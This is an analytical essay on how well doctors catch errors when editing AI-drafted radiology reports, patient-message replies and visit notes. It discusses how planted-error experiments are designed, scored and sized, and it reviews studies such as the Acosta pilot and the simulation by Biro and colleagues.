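Telling participants that half the drafts are faulty gives them information that doctors don't have at work. Researchers can instead give a general warning that AI systems make mistakes, as many products do, or say nothing. This choice can strongly affect which errors participants notice. Of the ten scientists who tested Martin-Boyle and colleagues' list, only one noticed invented citation details on a first reading, while eight found them with a checklist that asked about citations. Everyone used the checklist second, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the answers.

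Not telling participants about the planted errors is more realistic but involves deception. Evans and colleagues handled this by getting radiologists' written consent to a study without revealing which mammograms belonged to it. An ethics board approved the plan. The inserted cases had fictitious names, the hospital's system blocked them from official reporting, and a radiologist learned that a case was planted only when she tried to file an abnormal result. None of the radiologists said they had recognised a planted case. An experiment with draft letters needs the same protection, so that no patient receives a letter containing a planted error. Participants should also see the correct versions afterwards, in case someone remembers a false dose as true. In a crossover, this has to wait until they have finished both arms, and preferably until colleagues who might hear about it have finished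 too.

Participants need access to whatever would expose the error. If the draft gives the wrong potassium result and the doctor can't open the laboratory report, she could catch the error only by luck. Recording whether she opened the report helps distinguish a failure to check from a misreading of the figure.

Whether to set a time limit is a harder choice. If both arms have the same limit, researchers can compare accuracy for equal time, but editors can't finish early. Without a limit, researchers have to report the minutes spent alongside the errors. People may also stop checking earlier when errors are rare, since Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that searchers typically give up sooner in that case.

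Participants also need a reason to check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who would lose little from a mistake checks little. Money can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence still had the stronger effect. But a bonus for each planted error caught would encourage editors to change anything that looks doubtful, including correct text. Paying for the accuracy of the finished document avoids this and also works for people who write from scratch.

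### Scoring the finished documents

The scorer's first job is to decide what happened to each planted error. In the invented letter from earlier, the draft describes last week's potassium test as normal, although the laboratory marked it as high. The finished letter might contain any of these:

| Finished letter | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "Your potassium was high." | No error |
| "Your potassium was fine." | The same error in new words |
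| "Your potassium was a bit unusual." | A partial correction |
| "Your potassium was low." | A different false statement |
| Nothing about potassium | An omission |

In all five letters, an editor has changed or removed the faulty sentence, but only one letter is right. The number of edits therefore doesn't show how many errors an editor corrected. One editor can make a dozen changes to the tone and leave every error in place, while another fixes a dangerous dose by deleting a zero. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. That figure alone doesn't show whether they overlooked errors or had fewer to correct. They also found the AI-written abstracts more readable, which could be another reason they changed less.

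Before seeing the results, researchers have to decide how to score the partial correction and the wrong replacement. The wrong replacement, "low," can count as a retained error or a new one, but counting it as both would make the document total too high. The partial correction could count as half an error, or scorers could ask whether the patient would still be misled, which is harder to judge but closer to what matters.

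To find errors that editors introduce, scorers need to search the whole document, including the parts that were correct in the draft. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people who revised descriptions of videos sometimes added details that a viewer couldn't verify, so scorers may need a category for unsupported statements as well as false ones. The worst new errors occur when an editor acts on a *false alarm*, mistaking a correct statement for an error and making it wrong. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 percent of the planted errors but also disagreed with 10 percent of the system's correct ratings. At those rates, an editor of a text with 97 correct statements and three false ones would question about ten correct statements and catch about one false one. She may leave most of the ten unchanged after a second look, but the experimenter should count the ones she makes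 wrong.

The easiest way to handle severity is to have experts rate the planted errors before the experiment. They can't do this for the errors that participants make themselves, so graders have to rate those afterwards on the same scale. The graders shouldn't know which arm a document comes from, because someone who distrusts AI could find more fault with the edited drafts. Removing the formatting and mixing the documents helps, though an LLM's style may still reveal where some of them came from. Having a second person grade the same documents shows how much the scores depend on one grader's judgment.

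The answer key can also bias the comparison. A grader who knows where the planted errors are will find nearly all that survive, but will miss some errors in the documents written from scratch, which have no key. Editing will then look worse than it is. Researchers can avoid this by scoring twice. Blinded graders count the errors in every document without the key, which gives the totals for comparing the arms. Someone else uses the key to calculate the retention rate.

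### How many documents it takes

Errors that matter are rare enough that small experiments can't tell the arms apart. The radiology pilot by Acosta and colleagues found 0.38 clinically significant errors per report with the template and 0.27 with the draft, with standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.52. If those were the true values, the number of reports needed in each arm would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78² + 0.52²) / (0.38 − 0.27)² ≈ 570.

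The 1.96 is for the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80 percent power, meaning that an experiment of this size would detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many reports, about 2,280 per arm. The pilot had 30 reports in one arm and 29 in the other.

The formula assumes independent reports, but reports by the same person tend to be similar. In an experiment with separate groups, n therefore has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per person and ρ measures how similar those reports are. With 20 reports per person and a modest ρ of 0.05, the number of reports needed per arm rises from 570 to about 1,110, so each arm needs 56 readers. The problem is smaller in a crossover, because each reader's habits affect both arms.

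To show that drafts do no harm, researchers have to name the largest increase in errors they would accept and then rule out an increase that large. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because any experiment that is small enough will find none. If the limit is 0.11 errors per report and the arms are truly equal, the same formula again gives about 570 reports per arm.

Planting many errors is appealing largely because of these numbers. With more errors in the drafts, the arms are likely to differ more, so a few dozen documents may be enough to detect the difference. But the result then applies to drafts that are worse than most people will ever edit.

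### How results age

The longer an experiment takes to publish, the less its drafts resemble current ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected their errors from Mixtral-8x7B, an LLM small enough to run on their own machines, and Rao and colleagues based their list on a radiology model from 2024. Newer systems still make mistakes. In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers reported testing drafts from several AI systems, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and finding that the drafts often introduced errors and failed to ask patients relevant follow-up questions (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*). ReXErr's categories don't cover omissions such as a missing question.

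In the break-even condition, the number of errors people make without a draft (s) probably changes slowly, but the number of errors in the draft (k) can drop with each new model. The share of those errors that editors leave in (the retention rate, r) may rise at the same time, because the obvious errors disappear first and editors who rarely find anything stop looking. But r can't go above 1. If editors used to leave in 30 percent of the errors and k falls to a tenth, they will leave in only a third as many errors as before, even if they stop correcting anything. The remaining errors could still do more harm if they are the serious ones.

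Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by reporting what share of each type of error editors leave in the draft. Suppose editors leave 30 percent of wrong figures and 70 percent of omissions. If 80 percent of a draft's errors are wrong figures and the rest are omissions, editors leave 38 percent of errors overall. If a newer model's errors are 30 percent wrong figures and 70 percent omissions, the same editors would leave 58 percent. Readers can calculate this without repeating the experiment. The calculation assumes that editors check the new drafts as carefully as the old ones, which becomes less likely as they get used to good drafts.

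## Do radiologists make more errors when they correct a faulty draft?

The December 2024 radiology pilot by Acosta and colleagues included both planted errors and reports written without an AI draft. One board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors still training in the specialty) each reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from an AI draft for half and from the standard template for the other half. The scans that came with drafts varied by reader, so every scan was reported both ways.

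### A pilot with planted errors

The researchers simulated the drafts by having OpenAI's GPT-4 insert the findings from each scan's original report into a normal template. For half the scans, they also had it add one to three errors, such as including a finding that isn't on the scan or leaving out a real one. The readers looked at the scan, changed the text wherever they thought it was wrong, and signed it. An independent, experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The researchers lost one report to a recording error, which left 59.

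The reports that began as AI drafts had an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors (about eight in 30 reports), and those that began as templates had 0.38 (about 11 in 29). At least three-quarters of the reports in each arm had no such errors. The median reporting time fell 24 percent, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. Acosta and colleagues concluded that drafts could make reporting faster while maintaining accuracy, even when some drafts contain errors.

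### Was accuracy maintained?

With so few errors, the difference between the arms is very uncertain. Its standard error is roughly

√(0.52²/30 + 0.78²/29) ≈ 0.173,

where 0.52 and 0.78 are the standard deviations in the two arms. A 95 percent interval is therefore −0.11 ± 0.34, which runs from about 0.45 fewer errors per report with the draft to 0.23 more. An increase of 0.23 would mean 60 percent more errors than with the template, so the pilot doesn't exclude substantial harm. The calculation treats the 59 reports as independent, although three people wrote all of them and each scan appears up to three times. Acosta and colleagues allowed for this in their own analysis and found no significant difference, but they don't give an interval.

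The average also mixes faulty drafts with clean ones. The researchers compared each kind with the template and again found no significant difference, but they don't report the separate error rates. About 15 of the 30 reports in the draft arm began as faulty drafts. If all eight errors were in those 15, the corrected faulty drafts averaged 0.53 errors per report, more than the template's 0.38. If the errors were spread evenly, they averaged 0.27. The published figures fit either case, so they can't show whether radiologists make more errors with a faulty draft than with a template.

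The results suggest that the readers caught most of the planted errors. If the faulty drafts had two errors each on average, the readers received about 30, and at most eight of these (27 percent) remained as clinically significant errors. By comparison, peer reviewers missed 63 to 75 percent of serious flaws in manuscripts. The radiologists probably did better because they could check every sentence against the scan. They could have missed more than 27 percent of the planted errors, though, because some may have been too minor for the independent radiologist to count.

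A faulty draft may also contain fewer errors than the template. Suppose a scan shows five abnormalities. The template wrongly describes all five areas as normal, while a draft that omits one abnormality and invents another has only two errors. For a healthy patient, the template is already correct, so the faulty draft needs more correction. A draft may also affect readers differently because it looks like somebody's reading of the scan, while nobody takes a template as evidence about the patient.

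The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, true or false, so an invented finding would have stood out. Where a finding was missing, the radiologist would have seen only normal template text. Acosta and colleagues don't break down the remaining errors by type, so it isn't clear whether the highlighting helped. Radiologists might miss more invented findings at a hospital whose drafts aren't highlighted.

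Most of the time saved came from one reader, whose mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds. The second reader's mean fell from 361 to 322. The third reader's rose from 947 to 1,015, although that reader's median fell slightly. All three said the drafts reduced their mental effort, but they rated their likelihood of recommending the system to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of ten.

Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that one of them co-founded. The authors acknowledge that three readers are too few to generalise from and call for a large trial with real AI drafts. Real drafts could well be worse than the simulated ones, because even the clean drafts in the pilot drew on a radiologist's original findings.

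### Real drafts and signed reports

Much of the research on real AI reports doesn't examine corrected versions. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 peer-reviewed studies, mostly in radiology. The AI system produced the report by itself in 66 of them, and clinicians worked with the AI text while drafting in only 15. The reviewers judged 86 of the studies to have a high or serious risk of bias and none to have a low risk. Only six gave clinically interpretable results on errors, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. They left out preprints, so some of the newest systems are missing.

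*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors in signed reports. At the Northwestern University hospitals, radiologists could select a template that contained an AI draft of the X-ray report. The researchers compared 11,980 reports written this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the drafts. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

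Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, on a scale from disagreement with most of the report to agreement with every finding. The two groups of reports didn't differ significantly in their ratings or in the frequency of omissions or extraneous statements. The raters agreed with each other only fairly well.

The researchers also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it, and found 17 with the drafts and 16 before. Although the study was large, this comparison is imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about half as many addenda with the drafts to about twice as many. The count also leaves out errors that radiologists missed while editing a draft if nobody had a reason to look at the scan again.

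The study wasn't randomised, and because the draft was optional, radiologists may have used it mainly for the easier X-rays. It is still better evidence about ordinary hospital work than the pilot, because the drafts and patients were real and the radiologists signed the reports for use in care.

### Better scores without an error count

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI drafts. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients. Experienced radiologists scored the assisted reports at 4.36 out of five for quality and the unassisted reports at 4.12. The assisted group took 121 seconds per report, compared with 148 for the unassisted group. The trial measured the quality of preliminary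 reports, before a senior colleague had corrected and signed them, and didn't count errors.

It is unclear whether the higher scores mean fewer mistakes. The assisted group diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 percent of cases and the unassisted group in 36.1 percent, although both read the same X-rays. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior doctors the confidence to turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. The extra diagnoses could be pneumonia that the unassisted doctors missed or false findings that the assisted doctors accepted.

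In the preprint *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six junior and mid-level radiologists report on chest and abdominal CT scans with and without drafts. Two senior radiologists, who didn't know which reports used drafts, scored them for completeness and accuracy. For abdominal scans, completeness rose by about 11 percent and accuracy by about 9 percent with the drafts, but the juniors saved only 16 percent of their time and the mid-level group only 6 percent. For chest scans, the drafts saved about 30 percent of the time, and completeness and accuracy also rose.

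Wang and colleagues think abdominal reports gained more because radiologists working alone easily overlook small findings there, such as a kidney cyst. A draft that lists the cyst reminds the radiologist to check for it, which takes time but prevents an omission. In one example, the AI system missed a small pouch in the windpipe and the unaided radiologist missed a tiny lung nodule, while the edited report covered nearly everything. Editing can help more when radiologists make many errors on their own. An average score can rise when they avoid many small omissions, even if they also accept a few serious false findings.

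*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another review, describes a reader study that measured missed findings directly. In the study, readers detected 90.8 percent of widened mediastinal silhouettes (a broad shadow in the middle of the chest) with preliminary AI reports, up from 84.3 percent. This measure, called sensitivity, doesn't count false findings. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the AI model.

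In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, radiologists corrected AI drafts, and others compared the results with the original reports without knowing which was which. At least one of two raters found the corrected draft as good or better in 80 percent of cases from India and 66 percent of cases from a US hospital, compared with 63 and 54 percent for the uncorrected drafts. So correction helped, but the study didn't count the errors that remained. The paper also notes some poor edits, such as a whole sentence replaced by the word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). It acknowledges that a clinician may sometimes do worse with AI than alone, as happens in experiments where people classify X-rays with the help of an AI prediction.

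### How many errors could editors leave in?

These researchers didn't count errors in the corrected reports, but they did count them in the raw drafts and in the radiologists' original reports. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives both figures for a newer system. These figures are estimates of k and s, so they can show how careful an editor would have to be. If editors add no errors of their own, editing leaves fewer errors than writing from scratch as long as the retention rate is below s/k.

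| X-rays | Serious errors per AI draft (k) | Serious errors per radiologist's report (s) | Highest retention rate before editing is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, US, 2023 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 34% |
| Abnormal, India, 2023 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Editing is better at any rate |
| Mayo dataset, 2025 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 50% |

For the US X-rays, editors would have to remove about two-thirds of the serious errors in the AI drafts to match the original reports. The drafts for the Indian X-rays were slightly better than the original reports even without editing. The same AI system produced both sets of drafts, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result even if it buys the same product.

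Errors that editors add matter more when the drafts are better. If editors added one serious error in every 50 reports, the highest acceptable retention rate would fall from 50 to 17 percent for the Mayo reports, but only from 34 to 28 percent for the US reports, where the drafts were much worse.

All these figures depend on what the reviewers considered an error. In the study of the Mayo dataset, radiologists often disagreed about which sentences needed changing. In the 2023 study, reviewers saw only one frontal image and could mark a statement as wrong because it referred to an earlier scan they didn't have. The original radiologists often had earlier scans, so their true error rate may be lower than the table shows. Editors would then have to catch more of the draft's errors to match it.

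### Faster reports and less checking

The number of errors editors remove probably depends on how long they look, and many studies of AI drafts measure time more closely than errors. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time per chest X-ray report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays, it fell to 12 seconds. A radiologist can sign a normal report quickly because she has nothing to type or because she has hardly checked the image, and readers can't tell which from the time alone.

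Other time savings are also large. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, the more experienced of two neuroradiologists needed 28 minutes for 30 cases with AI help and 43 minutes without it. For abnormal chest X-rays, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gives an average of about 2.5 minutes with AI help and 5.5 minutes without it.

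But some radiologists get slower with AI drafts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists took 147 seconds per report with AI suggestions and 134 without, although the difference wasn't significant. Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a study of impressions, the short conclusions of radiology reports, in which AI drafts took 18.3 seconds to edit, against 12.2 for the radiologist baseline. Slower editing may mean that the draft was poor, or that the reader was checking it properly.

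Radiologists' impressions aren't enough to show whether they make more errors when correcting a faulty draft, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), reporting time fell from 26 to 13 minutes per CT scan, and the radiologists rated the drafts favourably. The researchers describe these ratings as preliminary perceptions and write that accuracy and clinical safety need a separate evaluation.

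## How many draft errors do doctors let through in messages and notes?

A primary care doctor answering a patient's message has less to check a draft against than a radiologist, who can compare every sentence with the scan. The primary care doctor often has only a few lines from the patient and the health record, and may have to decide from these whether a symptom is an emergency. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well doctors correct AI drafts of such replies. The researchers planted errors in the drafts, but they did not have any doctors write replies from scratch for comparison.

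### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

The 20 physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts and "sent" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

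The researchers checked whether each physician addressed the error before sending the reply, and they counted an insufficient correction as a miss. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, PC Med Project reports, and only one physician corrected all four.

The proofreading research suggests that the misspelling should have been the easiest error to catch, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians left it in. Some may have noticed it and decided that the patient would know which medicine they meant. Physicians had to know the current guidance to catch the vaccination error, and had to judge the patient's symptoms themselves to catch the two missed emergencies. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, but the difference between 13 and 15 misses is too small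 to show which errors are hardest to catch. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from about 43 to 82 percent.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft without changing anything. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors only whether doctors edit their drafts would count these edited replies as checked.

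Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. Yet 19 had sent at least one reply with an error in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. The physicians' good opinion of the drafts is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics lists other explanations from the study, including automation bias, exhaustion, and not considering other diagnoses once the draft offered a plausible one. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations, because all the physicians received the same proportion of faulty drafts and none answered the messages without a draft.

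The physicians missed about the same share of errors as peer reviewers miss in manuscripts, and apparently a much larger share than the radiologists missed in the pilot by Acosta and colleagues. If a draft reply left out a diagnosis, nothing in the draft would have drawn the physician's attention to it.

In ordinary practice, doctors might check drafts more carefully because they may know the patient and a mistake has real consequences. But they are also busier, and faulty drafts are probably rarer than the simulation's four in 18, which could make doctors less watchful. One live pilot suggests that doctors seldom send drafts unchanged. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that physicians in the pilot used 17.5 percent of their drafts and sent only 2.6 percent with few or no edits. If both figures are shares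 of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out with few or no edits. In the simulation, 35 to 45 percent of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. They may have been quicker to send drafts because no patient was waiting, or their drafts may have been better written.

### Would the doctors have made fewer errors without the drafts?

Four faulty drafts in 18 is about 22 in 100. If physicians miss 65 to 75 percent of them, 14 to 17 of every 100 edited replies contain one of these errors. Editing is worse than writing from scratch only if physicians working without a draft would send fewer faulty replies than that. With the average miss rate of two-thirds, this break-even point is just under 15 in 100. This assumes that physicians added no errors while editing. If they also introduced errors into three good replies in every 100, the break-even point would rise to about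 18.

Some of the physicians would probably have made the same mistakes without a draft. One who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed would have given outdated advice either way, and one who saw nothing alarming in the message about the child might still have blamed a stomach virus. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis with the draft, so the draft increased errors on this message only if fewer than 15 would have missed it on their own. The physicians could also have made mistakes in some of the other 14 replies, where the drafts had no planted errors.

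*Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a rough figure for unaided replies. The study used 200 questions that patients had asked on an online forum, with answers that volunteer ophthalmologists had written between 2007 and 2016. ChatGPT answered the same questions. Eight other ophthalmologists then rated the answers without knowing their source, and each answer received four ratings.

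In 24.6 percent of the ratings of the human answers, the reviewer found something incorrect or inappropriate. In 5.5 percent, the reviewer considered it of great clinical significance, and in 3.4 percent, thought the answer could lead to severe harm, such as a sight-threatening injury.

If doctors answering patient messages made errors in 24.6 percent of their replies, as on the forum, editing would have the lower error rate, since 14 to 17 percent of the edited replies in the simulation kept a planted error. But most of the forum errors were minor. If only the two missed emergencies count as serious, editing looks worse, with serious errors in about 8 percent of edited replies compared with 5.5 percent on the forum.

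Neither comparison is strong evidence. The volunteers on the forum were answering strangers, and advice from 2007 can look wrong to a reviewer in 2023, although Bernstein and colleagues removed answers that mentioned outdated treatments. The percentages are shares of ratings, so an answer that only one of its four reviewers faulted still counts toward them. The figure of eight in 100 on the other side of the comparison depends on the researchers' decision to put two missed emergencies among 18 drafts.

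Reviewers found incorrect or inappropriate material in 22.6 percent of their ratings of ChatGPT's unedited answers, and material of great clinical significance in 4.6 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from the one for the ophthalmologists' answers. With drafts this good, editing could leave fewer errors than writing from scratch even if doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in the drafts.

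Other comparisons of unedited AI replies with doctors' own are less consistent. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, dermatology staff rated physicians' replies as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while primary care physicians rated GPT-4's replies higher than doctors'. Two small studies, in urology and plastic surgery, found no clear difference. These studies used accuracy ratings rather than error counts, so they don't give an error rate for either kind of reply.

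### Oncologists who wrote first and edited afterwards

In an earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 100 invented cases of cancer patients with a question for their doctor, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages by hand and then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send. The study therefore included writing from scratch, but the errors in the drafts were GPT-4's own rather than planted.

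The oncologists also rated the unedited drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 percent), they thought sending the draft could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6 percent), they thought it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged the urgency of the patient's situation or failed to make it clear. Two of the four errors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues were of the same kind.

If doctors let through two-thirds of such drafts, about five in 100 edited replies could still cause severe harm or death. The forum's figure for severe harm was 3.4 percent. If oncologists writing unaided had the same rate, editing would be safer only if they let through fewer than 44 percent of the harmful drafts (3.4/7.7). But their unaided rate could be higher, because a wrong answer to a cancer patient may well be more dangerous than one about an eye complaint.

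Chen and colleagues recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply included, such as an instruction to come in urgently or advice on managing symptoms at home, but they didn't count the errors left in the edited replies. The content of the edited replies differed significantly from that of the handwritten replies (p < 0.0001) but not from that of the drafts (p = 0.81). The handwritten replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

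Compared with the handwritten replies, the drafts contained more explanation, more self-care advice and more instructions about what to do if things got worse. But they were less likely to include the doctor's next steps or a request that the patient come in for an examination. An oncologist who only checks whether each sentence is correct could easily overlook a missing request to come in.

The oncologists' replies were also more alike when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.10 for replies written from scratch and 0.52 for edited ones. Doctors who agree more aren't necessarily more accurate, because two people who keep most of the same draft will agree about its content, including any error they both leave in.

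Chen and colleagues suspect that automation bias and anchoring explain why the edited replies were similar in content to the drafts. They worry that doctors may be adopting the LLM's assessment when they only need help wording their own. The oncologists had already answered the messages themselves, so they could compare the draft with their own judgment. A doctor who sees the draft first might stay even closer to it. But the oncologists' task was to make the drafts acceptable, so they may also have kept correct advice that they wouldn't have written themselves. The similarity in content therefore doesn't show how often they kept errors.

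In *A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions* (2024), Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues had 13 retina specialists answer 21 common patient questions, then edit GPT-4's answers to the questions they had been given, timing themselves on both tasks. This study also included writing from scratch, and any errors in the drafts were GPT-4's own, not planted by the researchers. According to Hu and colleagues, the edited answers were rated best for overall quality, and the specialists produced them faster than their own. GPT-4's unedited answers did about as well on safety as the specialists' own, so the drafts were probably good before editing.

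The order of the tasks in both studies probably makes editing look better than it would be in practice. A specialist who has just answered a question knows what the answer should contain, so she can read the draft quickly and notice what is missing. In an ordinary inbox, the draft comes first, and she may never work out her own answer.

### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

An AI scribe is software that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note. These notes are longer than replies to messages. Because the doctor was present for everything a note should contain, she can check the draft against her memory, at least while the visit is fresh.

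*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The errors were the scribe's own, not planted by researchers, and no comparison group wrote notes from scratch. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In another 9.3 percent of cases, the draft included something from the conversation that didn't belong in the note or attributed it to the wrong person. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

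The physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3 percent) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't part of the plan. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The true error rates may be higher, because a physician who misses an error when editing a draft could also miss it when assessing the draft.

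Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 notes, and physicians left 14.9 percent of them unchanged. If these notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about eight in every 1,000 notes would go into the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower, since physicians may leave a note alone because it is good. But this calculation doesn't cover serious errors that remain in the notes physicians edit.

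Half the notes had 9 percent or less of their words changed. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent, and the scribe's errors can hardly explain such a wide range. Presumably some physicians rewrote for style and others accepted whatever was adequate. Neither figure shows what share of the draft's errors stayed in the signed notes. To measure that, researchers have to compare the draft and the signed note with what happened during the visit, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) points out that little research has compared even the drafts with the final notes in real records.

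In a simulation, researchers know what the doctor and patient discussed and can check whether each draft error remains in the finished note. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI-assisted documentation, including several simulations. They conclude that serious errors persist even under controlled conditions, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the doctor has to notice what is missing. Clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note in the simulations that measured editing time.

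The review also reports that LLMs hallucinated content in 1.47 percent of the sentences in their notes and omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcript. Of the hallucinations, 44 percent could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, as could 16.7 percent of the omissions.

The hallucination rate is per sentence of the note, while the omission rate is per sentence of the transcript, which is usually much longer. If a visit produces a transcript of 200 sentences and a note of 40, then at these rates the note would contain about 0.26 serious hallucinations (40 × 0.0147 × 0.44) and omit about 1.2 pieces of important information (200 × 0.0345 × 0.167). An editor who checks the note only for false statements would miss most of its serious errors.

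Doctors' own notes have gaps as well. O'Kane and colleagues report that, compared directly with clinicians, AI systems were less likely to leave information out but more likely to invent something or add irrelevant details. They also cite a study of nursing records in which half of the patient problems discussed were missing from the record. So even if the doctor adds nothing to it, an AI draft could lead to a note with fewer omissions than one written from scratch, but more false statements. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the false statements the doctor catches and how serious the remaining errors are.

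### What it costs to edit a draft

Doctors could catch more errors by rewriting more of each draft, but this takes time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much doctors would have to change to turn an AI draft into the reply they would have written. The study used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, mostly to train LLMs, and tested the drafts on about 700 messages. No doctor edited the drafts, so the study doesn't measure how long editing takes or how many errors doctors leave in.

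The researchers used an LLM to compare each draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. They measured recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision, the share of the draft that matches her reply. The best commercial system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, had a recall of 43 percent and a precision of 20 percent. To turn the draft into her own reply, the clinician would have to delete four-fifths of it and write more than half of the reply herself.

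Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two scores into an average that gives more weight to the lower one, and interpreted it as the reduction in editing. The estimated reduction was 25 or 26 percent for the best systems, and only 24 percent when another clinician's reply served as the draft. Since a colleague's reply can be sound, much of the estimated editing must reflect differences in what doctors choose to write.

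In Dartmouth's account of the research, Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the paper, says that a doctor who has to edit 75 percent of a message may spend more time and energy than if she wrote it from scratch. He guesses that she would have to edit less than 30 percent for the draft to help substantially. By this standard, even the best drafts in the study would be a poor starting point for a doctor who insisted on her own version.

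The doctors in the experiments were willing to accept versions that weren't their own. The oncologists shortened the drafts by only nine words on average, and in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, more than a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore probably overestimate how much doctors would edit in practice. A doctor saves time by accepting content she wouldn't have written herself, and most of it may be harmless. But she loses some of that time deciding whether each unfamiliar sentence is wrong or just different from hers.

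In live pilots, AI drafts haven't consistently saved time. In one that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies became longer. In another, the time spent on messages didn't change, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Doctors may value a draft because it makes the work less tiring, even if they don't finish any sooner.

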